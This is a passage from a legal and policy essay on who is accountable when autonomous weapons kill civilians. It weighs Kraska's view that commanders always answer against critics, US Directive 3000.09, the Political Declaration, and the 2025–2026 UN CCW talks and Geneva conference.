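In case (c), the tests were thorough, the model had a clean record and the colonel had chosen an area with little civilian traffic. The munition dived before the crew could react. A court would not convict the colonel under any version of criminal law discussed here, and a dereliction charge would fail because there was no neglect. A general could still order an inquiry or relieve the colonel for loss of confidence, though it would be hard to say what the colonel should have done differently.

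### Accountability without a conviction

Kraska can reply that conviction is only one form of accountability. All three colonels have to explain themselves to their superiors, who can end their careers without proving a crime. The law of armed conflict gives this reply some support. It requires those who plan attacks to take precautions to spare civilians. Spadaro points out that breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime, but according to the Red Cross commentary that Crootof quotes, failing to take necessary precautions, especially failing to seek precise information, deserves at least disciplinary sanctions.

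The reply meets Spadaro's objections, because Kraska does not require a weapon to be a subordinate or a crime to be complete. It also meets Crootof's objection to convicting people who did nothing wrong, provided that superiors don't punish the colonel in case (c) as if the colonel were at fault. It partly answers the problem of machine speed, because even a colonel who couldn't stop the attack in time could have read the test report and chosen the area carefully beforehand.

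It does not answer Human Rights Watch (2015), which wants the guilty punished and argues that international law requires personal accountability for war crimes. That argument applies to case (a) if the colonel's recklessness amounts to a war crime, and a reprimand would then be too little. It has much less force in case (c), where nobody had a guilty mind and so there was no war crime to punish. But the driver's family would still have no compensation, the main thing that Crootof's proposal would add.

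Insisting on the commander's accountability also risks blaming the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which pilots took the blame although automated systems had taken over much of the flying. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* warns that organizations can hold the wrong person in the chain accountable, or respond too weakly. If the colonel in case (c) loses the command because of a defect that the manufacturer hid, the manufacturer has still not been held accountable.

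Finally, the public may never learn what the superiors decided. Kraska lists political sanctions as one way to hold commanders accountable, but legislators cannot impose them for an operation they don't know about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could question the officials who had reviewed the weapon and publish a redacted finding. Malik and colleagues examined six such bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today.

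## How has the article been cited, and does later policy agree with it?

There is little documented engagement with Kraska's article. Of the writers discussed so far, only Spadaro is known to cite it, in a footnote that neither adopts nor disputes his thesis. Where she introduces the alleged gap, she names Heller, not Kraska, as the scholar who thinks critics overstate it. Kraska appears two notes later, after two scholars who would reshape command responsibility to allow for some kind of machine criminality. Spadaro sets him apart from them because his concept is broader than the criminal doctrine, but she does not mention there that he thinks it leaves no gap at all.

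A blog also listed *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* in a January 2021 notice of forthcoming work, printing the abstract without comment. A footnote and a notice are too little evidence to judge the article's influence, since other works may cite it and military lawyers can use its argument without citing it. It is unclear whether Kraska has since restated or changed his view, so any comparison with later policy has to use the 2021 version.

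### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department (now the Department of War) issued in 2012. According to Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), the department made only minor adjustments in 2017 and 2023. Most of the directive is therefore older than Kraska's article, so similarities between the two are not evidence that he influenced it.

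*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) quotes the 2023 text, which requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The text also requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* still described US policy as requiring appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

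American officials prefer "judgment" to "meaningful human control", the phrase many others in the debate use. In a 2018 working paper, they argued that an operator can have complete control over a weapon and still use it badly. In their view, judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. West concludes that the United States would allow a weapon to choose its own targets if the commander exercised appropriate judgment in deploying it.

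This is close to Kraska's view, since both rely heavily on what people decide before an attack. The directive also provides a standard for judging commanders, which his abstract lacks. A brigade commander who sends a drone over farmland without reading its test report has not taken appropriate care, and a prosecutor could cite the directive as a source of the duty that a dereliction charge requires. But a commander who did take appropriate care has met the standard even if the drone kills a farmer, so the directive does not support Kraska's claim that this commander is also accountable.

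### The Political Declaration

The United States also developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement from 2023. Thirty-two states endorsed it at first, and West counted 54 by September 2024. It covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets and weapons that choose them.

Under the declaration, military use of AI "needs to be accountable", including through use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Three of its ten measures bear most directly on this:

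- Personnel should take appropriate care in developing, deploying and using military AI.
- Defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system.
- People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Leah West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, wrote her paper to support Canada, which co-leads the declaration's working group on accountability with Portugal. "Appropriate care" is not an established term in the law of armed conflict or international criminal law, so she worked out what it requires. She reads it as requiring commanders and operators to make a conscious decision about the particular situation, based on what the system does, their training on it, what they know about the target and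 its surroundings, and the law. A commander who launched a drone out of habit, without asking who was in the area, would not meet this standard even if the drone hit only enemy vehicles.

West reaches nearly the same conclusion as Kraska, that existing doctrines are enough to maintain accountability, but she relies on command responsibility and state responsibility. Command responsibility is open to Spadaro's objection that a weapon cannot be a subordinate. State responsibility avoids that objection, but it holds the state accountable rather than the individual commander.

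She also argues that armed forces still have to define what commanders need before they can rely on an AI system for which they are legally liable. She says commanders need predictability, training and discipline, and she recommends that Canada write or revise its doctrine to provide them. This is more demanding than Kraska's thesis, because a commander can be formally accountable for a system that nobody has prepared them to use.

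### The UN expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states, which decide by consensus. Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the treaty for more than a decade, and from 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible agreement.

The December 2025 draft of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) came close to Kraska's language. Under it, states "must ensure individual accountability" for means or methods of warfare that involve lethal autonomous weapons, partly by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. The draft also called for understandable controls, written guidance and training. Kraska treats the commander's accountability as a fact of military life, whereas the draft requires states to bring it about.

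In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, but insisted that accountability means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is a serious challenge to Kraska. A captain can reasonably be held accountable for a ship that runs aground at night because the captain trained the watch and approved the course. If nobody could steer the ship, blaming the captain would be little more than a formality, unless the captain knew about the fault and sailed anyway. Kraska can likewise hold a commander accountable for knowingly deploying an uncontrollable weapon, but his answer is weaker if the commander had no reason to suspect that the weapon was uncontrollable.

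The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a draft paragraph calling for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Three days after the adoption, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the adopted text did not fully reflect the group's progress, but accepted it as a sufficient basis for negotiations. A United Nations transcript describes the result as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

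There is little dispute about the basic principle. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the convention's member states have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

It may be harder to say which human is accountable. The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the combination need not be fixed. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may validate it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances.

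That creates a difficulty for Kraska that Sari's post does not address. Suppose a naval radar wrongly classifies a civilian aircraft as hostile, software run by a joint headquarters assigns the target to an army battery, and the battery shoots it down automatically. Each unit's commander is accountable for one part. But Kraska writes of "the" commander who is directly and individually accountable, and here no single officer selected, supervised and employed the whole system. The officer who comes closest may be a senior one far removed from the attack.

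### The November 2026 review conference

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, that had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

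Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters gave up one term after another to win Russian and American support. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left its legal force undecided.

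Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. Farge quotes a diplomat from a country that supports new laws, who said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The decision created no new duty for commanders.

The American and Russian position resembles Kraska's. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, both governments argue that existing law is sufficient, while the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says others want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. The deadlock in Geneva is poor evidence about whether Kraska is right, because governments can support or oppose a treaty for other reasons. Someone could agree with him that a commander always answers for an autonomous weapon and still want a treaty that bans some of these weapons,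 because an inquiry after an attack does not undo the deaths. A government may also oppose a treaty simply because it wants to develop the weapons without restrictions.

### Rules for using the weapons

In his monograph for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, which does not necessarily reflect official policy, Brennan Deveraux argues that the loop terminology misleads people by focusing their attention on the last moments of a strike. In his view, humans are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. This stretches the word "control", since a designer who finished work years earlier cannot stop an attack. Still, his argument supports Kraska's decision to start from the commander's responsibilities rather than the machine's abilities.

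Deveraux's complaint is that Directive 3000.09 deals in detail with how officials approve and test a weapon before it enters service, but offers limited guidance on using it. He proposes four pillars to fill this gap:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons would receive special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** a commander could launch the weapon after a lawful planning process by certified staff. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.
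- **Restrictions:** the department would limit the types of targets and situations, and units would use a checklist to set further limits for each mission.
- **Accountability:** the department would write down how to report and investigate unintended attacks, and might keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety.

Kraska tests the framework on hunting important targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying ground to an enemy. In each case he finds that the US military has long let machines carry out part of the killing without direct supervision. Mines are the clearest precedent, because the officer who lays a minefield is responsible for where it is but does not choose who steps on it. But many states later banned anti-personnel mines, so being able to name the responsible officer did not make the weapon acceptable to them.

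If Deveraux is right, we can infer that Kraska has correctly identified who must answer, but that the US military has not told those people clearly enough what it expects of them. Their superiors can still relieve them of command, but a fair finding of neglect is harder to make without rules that the commander could have followed. Dickinson asked for a directive on incidents with autonomous weapons in 2018, and eight years later Deveraux was still asking for reporting and investigation procedures. His advice to let more junior officers launch the weapons makes those rules more urgent, because without them a captain could take the blame for a system that generals selected.

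### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Scharf and Bazzy see an accountability gap in Israel's use of AI to propose targets in Gaza. They want courts to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to what they call "AI-generated war crimes". Accessory liability punishes people who help others commit crimes.

Command responsibility fits these systems better than it fits autonomous weapons, because human officers serving under the commander approve the targets. But the doctrine still requires an underlying crime, and an officer who honestly trusts a mistaken recommendation may lack the mens rea for one. Courts have limited room to adapt the doctrine to such cases, because criminal law forbids them to convict people of something that was not a crime when they did it.

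This is also an inference, but the proposal counts against Kraska only if accountability has to include criminal punishment. He could agree that the criminal law needs reform and still maintain that an Israeli commander already answers to military and civilian superiors for how officers use the software. But if those superiors had approved that use, they would be judging a practice they were partly responsible for. An outside court would not have that conflict of interest, which is a good reason to want one even where military discipline works as Kraska describes.
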